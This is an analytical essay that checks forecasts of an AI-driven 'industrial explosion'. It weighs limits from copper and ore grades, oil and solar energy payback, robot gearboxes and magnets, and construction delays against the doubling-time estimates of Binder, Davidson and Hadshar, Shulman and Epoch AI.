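# Physical bottlenecks to rapid robot and capital doubling under AI

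## The claim that robots and factories could double every year

Physical capital is the machines, robots, buildings, power plants and other equipment that people use to produce things. The world's stock of it grows slowly, and the economy takes about twenty years to double. Some forecasters argue that artificial intelligence could shorten this to about a year. They reason that once AI and robots can do every job in a mine, in a factory or on a building site, factories can build more factories and robots, which build still more, without waiting for new human workers to grow up. This acceleration is called an industrial explosion.

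### What copies itself

In Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect a whole array of factories, "each producing parts for machines which produce parts for machines", to be able to copy itself, though no single robot in it could build another from raw materials. A robot arm contains motors, the motors contain copper, and the copper has to be mined, trucked to a smelter and processed using electricity from a power plant. The array has doubled when it has replaced whatever wore out and also produced a second excavator for every excavator, a second smelter for every smelter, and so on.

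A limited supply of workers prevents this today. A country that doubled its factories without doubling its workforce would have many idle factories. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that we consume about four-fifths of what we produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Under full automation, where machines can do every task production needs, the network of robots and factories would produce its own workers, so extra factories would be worth having.

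### Three forecasts

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, gave an early version of the forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He said that if the car industry switched to making robots and produced the same mass of machines as now, it could make a billion human-sized robots a year. At first, people coached by an AI through a headset would make up for the shortage of robots. He then estimated how long the robots, computers and factories would need to produce their own equivalent. A $50,000 robot that does a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work a year pays for itself in months, but Shulman warned that this makes the physical process look faster than it is. A factory that normally earns back its cost over ten years would have to do so in one, which multiplies the capital cost about tenfold. He expected mass production, better designs and the disappearance of wages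 to offset that increase, and his estimate of a doubling time under a year, falling later to months, depends heavily on that judgement.

A year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman added figures for particular industries. TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. The best solar panels take less than a year to generate the energy used to make them, though he granted that a rush to build solar factories would lengthen that time.

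In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in 2025, superintelligent AI takes over existing factories inside special zones with few regulations, much as governments took over factories in the Second World War. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. On its own, the zones' economy would double in about a year, and trade with the ordinary economy speeds up its growth. A million robots a month is about 750 times the pace of 2025, when manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. One of the scenario's reference points is that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. This offers some support for fast doubling, but a car is simpler than a car factory, and the comparison leaves out the steel mills and mines needed for both.

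In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Alexander recalls that Ford's Willow Run plant was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it. He himself is sceptical that superintelligence could manage a comparable conversion in one year.

Davidson and Hadshar are the most explicit about their arithmetic. They expect an early phase in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output perhaps tenfold, then autonomous robot factories, and eventually very small machines that double in days or weeks. For the first generation of autonomous factories, with today's physical technology, they estimate a doubling time "on the order of a year", though their appendix gives a looser figure of "a few years". They call the work a rough research note.

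### Two quick estimates

One of them compares what factories produce with what factories are worth. Davidson and Hadshar's figures for US manufacturing in 2022 are $2.6 trillion of value added (a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms) and $5.4 trillion of physical capital, though they mistakenly write "billion" for both. The *Gross Domestic Product* series for manufacturing on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, shows $2.68 trillion for that year. FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Private and government fixed assets* shows $53.4 trillion for all American fixed assets other than housing, so manufacturing's share must be in the trillions too. The error doesn't affect the result, which depends only on the ratio of the two figures.

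Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives about two years for the factories to produce their own value. This assumes the new equipment stands idle until the full second set is ready. If each new machine is used as soon as it is built, the stock grows at 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year. A stock growing continuously at rate *g* doubles in 0.69/*g* years, so this one would double in about 1.4 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then lower their estimate from two years to one or less. Wages are roughly half the cost of producing capital, and they expect the gains from running factories around the clock to outweigh the cost of the robots that replace workers. They think superhuman management might shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. Without that assumption, the estimate stays closer to two years than to a few months. The calculation also leaves out factors that would lengthen the doubling time. It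 ignores wear, and if 8% of the equipment wore out each year, growth would drop from 0.48 to 0.40 and the doubling time would rise to 1.7 years. It also treats a dollar of frozen pizza as equivalent to a dollar of machine tools, and it omits the power stations and mines that supply the factories.

Their other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot takes to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night (three times the hours) at the pace of the best workers (twice the output) would do $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the cost of building the factory that made the robot, because the factory's owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of robots. If the whole system must double in one year, that share grows tenfold, which is the same point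 Shulman makes.

How much this matters depends on the factory's share of the robot's cost, for which Davidson and Hadshar give no figure. Call the share *s* and the doubling time *T*. In thousands of dollars, the robot has to earn

240*T* = 100(1 − *s*) + 100*s* × (10/*T*)

The left side is the robot's work over one doubling. The right side is the ordinary costs, plus the factory's share scaled up because the factory has to pay for itself in *T* years instead of ten. *T* is about ten months if the factory is a tenth of the cost, 1.3 years if it is a third, and still only two years if it is the entire cost. Davidson and Hadshar also reach one to two years at this stage. They then cut the figure to about a year or less, because today's robot prices include a good deal of human mental work that AI would supply almost free.

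They rightly put less weight on this method. It values robot work at human wages, which are high because human workers are scarce. If there were billions of robots, nobody would pay $240,000 for a year of one robot's time. The payback calculation is a good guide to how badly investors would want the first robots, but estimating the growth of the whole network requires knowing what its parts physically need from each other.

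### Binder's calculation

Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tried to estimate how quickly robots and factories could double. His technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), starts from input-output tables, the official accounts of what every industry buys from every other. The American tables for 2017 distinguish about 400 industries. He added data on each industry's equipment and buildings, how quickly they wear out, and how many hours a week plants run.

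Suppose nobody consumes anything and all output goes back into production. The output of each industry then has three uses, and for the economy as a whole they must add up:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists each industry's yearly output. *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car, and *Dx* is what replaces worn-out equipment. *B* is how much capital each industry needs per dollar of yearly output (its capital intensity), so *gBx* is the new capital required for everything to grow at rate *g*. The fastest steady growth that satisfies the equation is called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it. The solution also gives the size each industry must be relative to the others.

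In an economy with a single industry, the annual growth rate is *g* = (1 − *a* − *d*)/*b*, where each dollar of output uses up *a* dollars of inputs, causes *d* dollars of wear and needs *b* dollars of capital. With invented values of 0.50 for *a*, 0.05 for *d* and 0.75 for *b*, *g* is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6, and the economy doubles in about 14 months. If human workers receive 30 cents of every dollar of output and spend it on themselves, only 15 cents remain to reinvest, and *g* falls to 0.2. Even that rate could not last long, because the workforce does not grow by a fifth every year and the new machines would soon lack operators. Free labour changes the result so much because it removes both the wages and the shortage of operators.

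Binder then stopped treating robots as free and counted them as equipment that the network has to produce. He assumed that each robot needs a $30,000 body and enough computing to match a human brain, based on a mid-range estimate. This slows growth modestly. Making both ten times as expensive slows it more, but the economy still doubles in about a year and a half with plants running at emergency utilization, close to round the clock as in wartime.

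The table shows how his growth rates change as he adds each allowance, with doubling times in brackets. The last column gives a theoretical limit, where every plant runs all 168 hours of the week.

| Allowance (cumulative) | Today's utilization | Emergency utilization | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
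| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1 year) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Waiting time for equipment and buildings | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| A large share of output consumed | 0.23 (3 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots can service machines quickly but cutting tools still go blunt. His headline figures are therefore growth rates of 0.59 and 0.95 a year, which correspond to doubling every 1.2 years or every nine months.

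The method has a respectable record. Wassily Leontief, who invented it, used his tables in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But he was projecting an economy with roughly the same structure as the existing one. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to nearly 20%. Binder estimates that getting there from today's economy would take several years, and the growth rates in the table apply only after that. Industry-wide averages can also hide a shortage of a single component that is hard to produce.

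The figures therefore give the fastest growth possible with American production methods of 2017, assuming that full automation has already happened and everyone reinvests everything. Binder regards his numbers as conservative because better technology could push the rate higher. But he does not estimate the probability that machines will ever do all the work, and he concedes that economists who expect slow growth may be right about that. The person who shared Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum fairly observed that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is.

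### The premises

Taken apart, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. Machines can do every task that production requires.
2. Supplies of materials and energy can keep pace with the machines.
3. Builders can finish plants, and suppliers can make parts, fast enough.
4. Owners reinvest most of what they produce, and governments allow them to.

Binder simply assumes the first premise. Economists who grant it tend to agree that growth would rise. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, for example, conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise growth. Binder accounts for the second premise by doubling the capital for mining and fuel, as a stand-in for poorer ores and the move away from oil and gas. For the third, he assumes an average delay of one month before a piece of equipment produces anything, and six months for a building.

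The fourth is partly a matter of taste, but Binder thinks competition would settle it. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the second's output after two years. This is a good argument about rivals who are free to build, but it is weaker where voters or regulators don't want the factories.

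### Delay, drag and ceiling

A premise can also fail partly, in which case the effect on growth matters. A stock of 100 machines that doubles every year grows to 1,600 after four years.

A delay postpones growth once. If permits and slow adoption hold everything up for three years, the stock reaches 1,600 in year seven and then keeps doubling every year. Binder treats the slow spread of new technology as this kind of delay, and calls a few years of it a rounding error next to the uncertainty about when human-level AI arrives. That seems reasonable for the world as a whole, but it is less comforting for a country that starts late, since by his own arithmetic a rival with a two-year head start has four times the production.

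A drag permanently lowers the growth rate. If each doubling takes two years instead of one, the stock needs eight years to grow from 100 to 1,600 instead of four. The gap to the original path keeps widening, because the next sixteenfold increase also takes eight years. Consumption is a drag of this kind. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months.

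A ceiling stops growth at some level. If there is only enough of an essential material for 800 machines, a stock of 100 that doubles every year reaches that limit in three years and stays there. How much a ceiling matters depends on how high it is. One at a thousand times today's stock is about ten doublings away, so it would hardly matter to anyone planning for the next five years.

The same shortage can be a delay, a drag or a ceiling. Suppose robots need a part that few firms make. The shortage is only a delay if the network can build more plants for that part and then continue as before. It is a drag if the extra plants tie up more capital for every robot from then on. It is a ceiling only if the part depends on something that nobody can produce more of or replace.

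## Raw materials and energy

Copper is a good test of whether materials can keep pace, because motors, transformers and wiring all use it. Binder estimates that people have mined about 800 million tonnes in total and that nearly all of it is still in use. Doubling this stock every year would require a continuous growth rate of 0.693 a year, so mines would at first have to produce 0.693 × 800, or about 555 million tonnes a year, some 24 times what they produce now.

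The inputs are mostly accurate. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), the US Geological Survey's annual summary, puts world mine output at 23 million tonnes in both 2024 and 2025. It gives past production up to 2015 as 600 million tonnes. Another decade at a little over 20 million tonnes a year brings the total to roughly 800 million. The summary has no figure for how much of that copper is still in use. If only two-thirds were, mines would have to produce 16 times today's output instead of 24.

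The calculation is only an illustration, because robots and factories don't need to double all the world's copper. In the United States, 42% of copper products go into buildings and only 7% into industrial machinery. An automated network would also start small. If it began with 1% of the world's copper stock and doubled every year, it would at first need 5.5 million tonnes a year, about a quarter of present output. Two years later it would hold 4% of the stock and need nearly everything that today's mines produce. Existing mines could therefore supply the first two doublings if the network outbid most other buyers by the end, but further doublings would require new mines.

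### Opening mines fast enough

A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought note objected that new mines take far too long, citing averages of more than a decade from exploration to a feasibility study, 1.8 years for planning and environmental permits, and 2.6 years for construction and starting production. Unlike a robot factory, which a company can put almost anywhere, a mine has to be where the ore is.

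One of the note's two authors replied that robots could double in less than three years even if a mine takes three years to build. If robots double every year, there are eight times as many after three years, and they can open eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. Mines would take a larger share of the robots' work, but the author thought this was affordable because mines cost much less than the rest of manufacturing's equipment.

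Long construction times need not slow growth if investors start mines early enough, but this requires a lot of building ahead of demand. If the economy doubles every year and mines take three years to build, there must be seven under construction for every one of the same size in operation. Investors have to commit to those seven before the robots that will use their copper exist. If they are too cautious once, growth pauses until the missing mines open, but if they are always too cautious, recurring shortages slow growth persistently.

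The reply also leaves out exploration. That may not matter for a while, because companies already know where a lot of copper is. According to Flanagan, identified deposits contain 2.1 billion tonnes, including copper already mined. That is about 2.6 times what people have mined so far, enough for not quite one and a half doublings of the world's stock. The Survey estimates that undiscovered deposits contain another 3.5 billion tonnes. Once the economy depends on those, a decade of exploration could seriously delay growth. The author asked how much of the critic's timetable was red tape, and how much faster the work would go if people or robots worked day and night with ten times the money. Those questions are worth asking about exploration too. Robots could drill at many sites at once, but each round of drilling depends on the results of the last, so the time would not shrink in proportion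 to the number of robots.

The critic also doubted that anyone would finance a mine that earns nothing for years if fast growth pushed up interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain that fast growth should raise rates because people who expect to be very rich next year have little reason to save today, which leaves lenders with less to lend. The author conceded that higher rates would raise costs, but answered that AI would bring in huge revenues and that the network would make its own equipment instead of borrowing to buy it.

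Long construction times slow growth even when a company makes its own equipment. An excavator that spends two years preparing a mine could have helped make more excavators instead. If a company spreads its spending evenly over a 2.6-year build, the average dollar is spent 1.3 years before the mine opens. In an economy that doubles every year, that dollar could have grown to about $2.50 elsewhere by then, so the mine effectively costs two and a half times as much. This slows growth, but not by a huge amount. Doubling the capital for mining and fuel lowered Binder's growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.70.

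### Poorer ores

Miners take the best deposits first. The average grade of copper ore, meaning the share of the rock that is copper, has fallen from roughly 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today, so producing a tonne of copper now means digging up and crushing about 200 tonnes of rock. Binder assumes that the equipment a mine needs per tonne of metal rises in inverse proportion to the grade, so halving the grade doubles the rock to be processed and the trucks and mills needed. Smelting costs don't rise, because smelters receive concentrate of the same quality whatever the ore's grade.

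He then estimates how far grades would fall if the economy grew with its present methods:

| Size of economy | Grade of the poorest copper ore mined | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | about 1.4 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | about 3.3 |

Even tripling the capital needed to mine each tonne would have little effect on growth, because mining makes up only about 4% of the supply chain for new capital. Steel is the main metal in the economy Binder models, and iron ore is plentiful enough that an economy ten times the size would need at most 1.4 times as much mining capital per tonne. He calculates that declining ore grades across all metals would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 per year, adding roughly a week to a doubling time of ten and a half months.

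Mining lower-grade ores works as long as costs rise smoothly, which they may not. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals such as copper, nickel and zinc occur in two different forms, with little in between. Some of the metal forms its own mineral grains, which a mill can separate by crushing and flotation. The rest sits as single atoms inside the crystals of ordinary rock. A plant would have to break down the whole rock chemically to extract them, using an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Geologists call this jump the mineralogical barrier, and for copper they think it lies at a grade of around 0.1%. Iron and aluminium are so common that they have no such barrier.

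An input that makes up a small share of costs can still raise them substantially if its price increases enough. If an input accounts for 1% of total costs, tripling its price raises total costs by 2%, but a hundredfold increase roughly doubles them.

Binder concedes in his appendix that smooth extrapolation "probably breaks down" for copper at ten times today's economy. His figures suggest it would break down earlier. He gives an ore grade of 0.2% as the practical floor for conventional milling, and the grades in his table fall below that before the last row. If nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, a tenfold stock would take about 8 billion tonnes. The Survey's total, which includes past production and undiscovered deposits, is 5.6 billion tonnes, or seven times the present stock. That allows fewer than three doublings. Geologists may well find more, and Binder counts another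 0.23 billion tonnes in nodules on one part of the Pacific floor, but the nodules would cover only a small part of the shortfall.

So with today's designs, copper really is a ceiling, and a fairly low one.

### Doing without copper

Aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, is the obvious substitute for copper. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Binder estimates that motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times as large for the same output, which could be acceptable in most factories. Flanagan lists aluminium as a substitute in power cable, electrical equipment, car radiators and cooling tubes.

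Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours. Replacing all 555 million tonnes of copper a year in the opening calculation would take about half that weight of aluminium, or 280 million tonnes. Smelting that much would take about half a terawatt of continuous power, adding less than 3% to the world's current energy use of about 18 terawatts. The limit on copper supply would therefore slow growth only slightly if engineers can redesign the machines to use aluminium. They would have to do so before the shortage arrives, because a factory tooled for copper windings can't change over in a week.

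Some of the rarer metals are harder to replace. Manufacturers add dysprosium, a rare earth, to strong magnets so that they keep working when hot. Most of it comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar, where it is mixed with other rare earths that few people want. Binder estimates that getting enough for five to ten times today's magnets would mean processing 50 to 100 times the dysprosium's mass and discarding most of the rest. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths, but they store about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their volume, so motors that use them have to be bigger, which is a drawback in a robot's arm. These problems would slow growth in robot production but not cap it, because the metal exists and ferrite magnets work.

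Davidson and Hadshar's general case for optimism is that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people found new deposits, used less or switched to something else. Binder, in his interview with Moorhouse, also discussed why scarcity "isn't a hard barrier". This historical argument is weaker for larger amounts of future growth. Another reader pointed out that output has grown 10,000 to 100,000 times over the past 10,000 years. On that record, it would be surprising if shortages limited growth within the next tenfold increase, but not especially surprising within the next thousandfold. Copper fits this well, since the difficulties start just short of ten times today's stock.

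### Oil and the switch to electricity

Unlike metals, which stay in use after they are mined, oil is used up when it burns, so the limit depends on how much oil the economy consumes in building its capital. Binder estimates that the world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover another 1,500 billion. About a third of past consumption, some 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and machines that now exist. Quadrupling the economy would mean building three more such sets, which would take 1,500 billion barrels, all the recoverable oil that is left. The oil would run out before the economy quadrupled, because cars, ships and aircraft would be burning it too.

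Natural gas would last longer than oil. The world has used only about 16% of its recoverable gas, and Binder expects geology to become a serious limit only when the economy is around eight to ten times its current size. Coal would last longer still, though burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. Some companies already turn coal or gas into liquid fuel commercially. Oil supply would therefore limit growth after about two doublings only if the economy still depended on oil, though replacing it would cost money.

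In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* (2026), Binder estimates how much replacing fossil fuels with solar power would slow growth. With today's energy supply, he finds that the economy's growth rate could reach 1.15 a year, doubling its size every seven months. This is faster than his earlier figures, partly because he now excludes equipment that only serves human workers. When he replaces fossil fuels with electricity from today's solar panels, the growth rate falls to 0.48 a year and the doubling time rises to 1.4 years.

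Switching to solar slows growth much more than anything in the metals calculation, and much more than Binder's earlier allowance for poorer ores and the move away from oil and gas. If the switch cut his earlier growth rate of 0.79 in the same proportion, the rate would fall to 0.33, and the economy would double about every two years instead of every 11 months. The cut might be somewhat smaller in an economy that started with slower growth. But the solar figure seems to leave out batteries, and Binder's earlier work found that adding them slows growth substantially. A first generation of robot factories running on today's solar technology would probably take closer to two years than one to double.

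### How quickly solar panels repay their energy

Solar power slows growth so much because of its energy payback time, the time a power source takes to generate as much energy as it took to make. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if nothing else limited production and all the energy went into new panels, the stock could not grow by more than 10% a day. In general, the growth rate can't exceed one divided by the payback time.

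Binder calculates a payback time of 1.57 years for electricity from today's solar panels, counting the energy and materials used throughout the supply chain. This limits growth to a rate of 0.64 per year, so solar power can't double in less than about 1.1 years. The economy as a whole grows more slowly because it also needs energy for other things. Shulman's estimate of less than a year covered only the best panels.

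In a comment on Davidson and Hadshar's note, one reader cited solar panels' energy payback times of one to four years as a "hard limit" on the growth of solar-powered factories. Another replied that no law of physics requires a panel to take a year to generate the energy used to make it. Duckweed, a small floating plant powered by sunlight, can double in a few days. Duckweed doesn't have to power industrial processes such as aluminium smelting, so the comparison shows only that the limit comes from present designs.

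Binder's reply is more useful because he designs an actual system. Manufacturers build solar panels to last about 25 years outdoors, and most of a panel's mass serves that purpose. An economy that doubles every few months would do better with flimsy panels that last one year. His design combines very thin light-absorbing layers with plastic film, lightweight wiring and iron-air batteries. A version that stores power for the night and sends it 1,000 kilometres would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Including the energy and time needed to build the factories, the power system could double in 16 days.

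It would be too generous to apply that to the first robot factories.

The design assumes decades of engineering advances, and nobody yet makes its most important component, a solar cell with two stacked absorbing layers, on a large scale. AI might bring those advances sooner, but the first factories would have to run on whatever solar panels existed when they opened.

Engineers could remove most of the drag from energy by cutting the panels' payback time about sixfold, to three months, rather than a hundredfold. Binder calculates that growth could reach about 1.5 a year if energy were free, which means the rest of the economy takes about 0.67 years to reproduce its own value. Adding a three-month payback time gives 0.92 years, or growth of about 1.1 a year, roughly what fossil fuels allow. The same rough calculation with today's panels gives growth of 0.45 a year, close to Binder's 0.48,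 so it seems a fair guide.

According to *Cheap Power*, building 100 terawatts of the new panels, between five and six times the world's present energy use, would take more iodine and caesium than current reserves contain. Companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible. Tin would run short at around 1,000 terawatts. These limits apply to one particular panel composition, and the first is more than two doublings above present energy use.

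### Turbines, transformers and grid connections

In the early years, the network would have to get its electricity from ordinary power stations and grids. A gas-fired station needs turbines, nearly every large site needs transformers to change the voltage, and a new plant usually has to wait while the grid operator studies whether the lines can handle it. Binder puts delivery times at weeks for standard machinery and more than a year for specialized items.

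A long delivery time can come from a long queue or from slow manufacturing, and the two have different effects. If a firm makes 100 turbines a year and has orders for 400, a new customer waits four years, even if each turbine takes only six months to make. If the firm adds enough capacity to clear its backlog, the wait falls to six months, so the queue was a delay. The remaining six months are a drag, because manufacturing time ties up capital in every later round of growth. Neither is a ceiling, because factories can make more turbines and transformers, which consist mainly of common metals.

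Queues for a grid connection also cause delays, some of which a network can avoid by generating its own power. Putting the factories next to the solar panels saves wire too. In Binder's design with batteries, the payback time is about four days when the power is used on site, compared with ten when it travels 1,000 kilometres. But an isolated site cannot import power during a cloudy week, so it needs more storage or has to leave its machines idle.

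## Factories, robot parts and chips

Even with enough metal and electricity, manufacturers would still have to build factories and make robot parts. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated how quickly they could do this if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Output of humanoid robots had been doubling every six months and reached about 16,000 in 2025. That pace is a poor guide to the future, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Makers of robotic arms, who sell to industrial customers, produce about 570,000 a year and take roughly eight years to double their output.

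Wartime production gives a better idea of how fast manufacturers can expand when the need is urgent. American output of fighter planes grew by 25% a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, doubling every eight months. During the war in Ukraine, American and European production of artillery shells went from almost no growth to growing 1.7-fold a year, doubling every 16 months. Starting from nothing took longer, as the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry, even with wartime urgency and huge government spending.

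All of these manufacturers could take workers, metal and machine tools from the rest of the economy. A robot network could do the same while it was small, but not once it made up most of the economy. The wartime record is therefore better evidence for a fast start than for doubling year after year.

Building the factories looks manageable. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced trial cars eight months after construction began. Epoch AI expects that, with unlimited money, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and over two years in most Western countries, where converting a car plant would be quicker. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and some 40,000 people to build the plants.

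### Gearboxes and magnets

Parts are a tighter limit, especially reducers. A reducer is the precision gearbox between a robot's motor and its joint, which trades speed for force. Epoch AI's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers, for joints that carry heavy loads, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year:

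3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids

2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids

Today's suppliers could therefore support at most 500,000 humanoids a year, and only if nobody else bought reducers. That is about 31 times 2025 output, so production could double almost five times before reaching the limit.

Elaborate hands would reduce the number of robots that the parts supply allows. Epoch AI's humanoid also uses 12 strain-wave reducers, a compact type for wrists and fingers, and the world makes about 12 million a year. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* reports 50 actuators (the motor units that move joints) in the hands of Tesla's latest Optimus robot. If each of those actuators also needed a strain-wave reducer, a robot would use 62, and the present supply would cover fewer than 200,000 robots a year.

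A shortage of reducers would only delay robot production, because manufacturers can make more of them. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres, compared with nanometres in chipmaking, and don't need clean rooms. Epoch AI expects output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and thinks a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand surges.

If the surge came at the end of 2027, Epoch AI thinks manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. In the AI 2027 scenario, the robot zones reach a rate of 12 million a year two years earlier. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Epoch AI assumes ordinary human managers and engineers. It sets aside superintelligent management and robots that build robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves.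 Epoch AI forecasts how soon a robot industry could get going, but doesn't estimate how fast that industry would double afterwards.

Some estimates are much higher. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates, as Shulman does, that converted car factories could make about a billion robots a year. Todd thinks they might reach that rate in less than five years. But making a billion humanoids a year would take 2,000 times today's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. To reach that in five years, suppliers would have to double their output 11 times, or once every five and a half months. American tank makers reached that pace in the Second World War, but it would be very hard to sustain for 11 doublings. One of Todd's readers objected that robot joints would need tighter fits than cars do, and expected the move from laboratory to factory to take 20 years.

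Unlike Epoch AI, McKinsey considers strain-wave reducers harder to scale than cycloidal ones, because only a few firms make them and the tolerances are tighter. It also expects shortages of the strong rare-earth magnets used in actuators. Actuators account for 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. China does about 90% of the world's magnet processing and refining, and has recently changed its export licensing. Elon Musk has said that magnet shortages affected production of Optimus. A country that China refused to supply would have to build its own processing plants before it could make robots, a delay that factories in China would not face.

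### How waiting slows growth

Construction time slows every round of growth for factories, as it does for mines. Suppose a stock of capital would grow at rate *g*₀ if new machines started work immediately, but each one has to wait *T* years. The machines that start today were produced by the smaller stock of *T* years ago. If the stock grows steadily at rate *g*, it was smaller then by a factor of e^(*gT*), so

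*g* = *g*₀ / e^(*gT*), or *g* · e^(*gT*) = *g*₀

Binder uses this formula in a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. With his growth rate of 0.79 for an automated economy at emergency utilization, it gives:

| Wait for all new capital | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| 3 months | 0.67 | 1.0 years |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 years |

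If builders commit materials evenly throughout construction, the average wait is half the construction time. A six-month build, which Epoch AI thinks is possible in China, then corresponds to the three-month row, and a two-year Western build corresponds to the one-year row. If both started with the same amount of capital, the faster builders would have about twice as much after four years.

In practice, long delays mainly affect buildings, which make up about half of the capital in Binder's fastest-growing economy. He calculates that growth would fall to 0.49 instead of 0.37 if buildings came into use two years late and equipment immediately.

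Long waits also reduce the benefit of better factories. With a two-year wait, doubling *g*₀ from 0.79 to 1.58 raises actual growth only from 0.37 to 0.54. This matters because Binder expects automated factories to need less capital than today's, since they could do without offices and without driver's cabs in their vehicles. He estimates that removing what exists only for human workers would allow growth of 0.88 a year, and that flimsier equipment, better management and more labour-intensive methods might raise it to 1.28, a doubling every six and a half months. He is much surer of the 0.88 figure than of the 1.28. Both assume that permits take no time and that builders match the fastest construction yet demonstrated.

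### Too little machinery to start with

These growth rates apply only after the economy has shifted towards making machinery. To estimate how long that would take, Binder divided the American economy into 71 industries and modelled a planner who chooses, at every moment, how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to install new equipment. In the model, no industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and people consume at least as much as they do now.

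He measures progress by energy output, since every industry needs energy and power plants take a lot of capital to expand. Machinery and metal production double within months, but energy takes 2.4 years even if plants run close to round the clock, new equipment starts work immediately and owners reinvest everything beyond today's consumption. If they save half of all output and new capital takes six months to start work, energy output first doubles in about 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. The shortage of machinery therefore causes a one-time delay of about two years, which is long for anyone who expects the economy to double in the first year after full automation.

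Saving more would not speed up growth much, and above a savings rate of about 70% it would not speed it up at all, because machinery makers are already expanding as fast as they can. Long construction times slow growth more. If half of output is saved and construction takes one year, the first doubling takes 5.8 years.

At emergency utilization, Binder's model has about 20 million robots in use after four years. That roughly fits Epoch AI's more optimistic range, which is reassuring because Epoch AI worked up from individual parts and Binder worked down from whole industries. But Binder assumes that robots can do every job from the start and that automated builders are already skilled, so the early years would probably go more slowly than he calculates.

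### Hands, wear and unwritten know-how

Robots that can do every job may be a long way off. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems could run and expand all the mines, factories and power plants they depend on, even if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

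Lee doubts that today's robot hands are close to good enough. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do, and Binder gives some good evidence for her view. Operators have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks that have no sense of touch. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the machines the robots operate to have bigger knobs.

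His argument about durability is stronger. Six years before the debate, he watched small robots deliver lunch at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. They still haven't, and he suspects that repairs and thin profit margins are part of the reason. Hardly anyone would buy a humanoid that had to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor had worn out.

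On Binder's figures, the cost of a repair matters more than how often a robot breaks. He assumes that a $30,000 robot does about $260,000 of work a year, or $5,000 a week, so it must last at least six weeks to earn back its price. If its elbow motor failed after one week, an owner who had to scrap the robot would lose $25,000, but one who could replace the motor for a few hundred dollars would still make a large profit.

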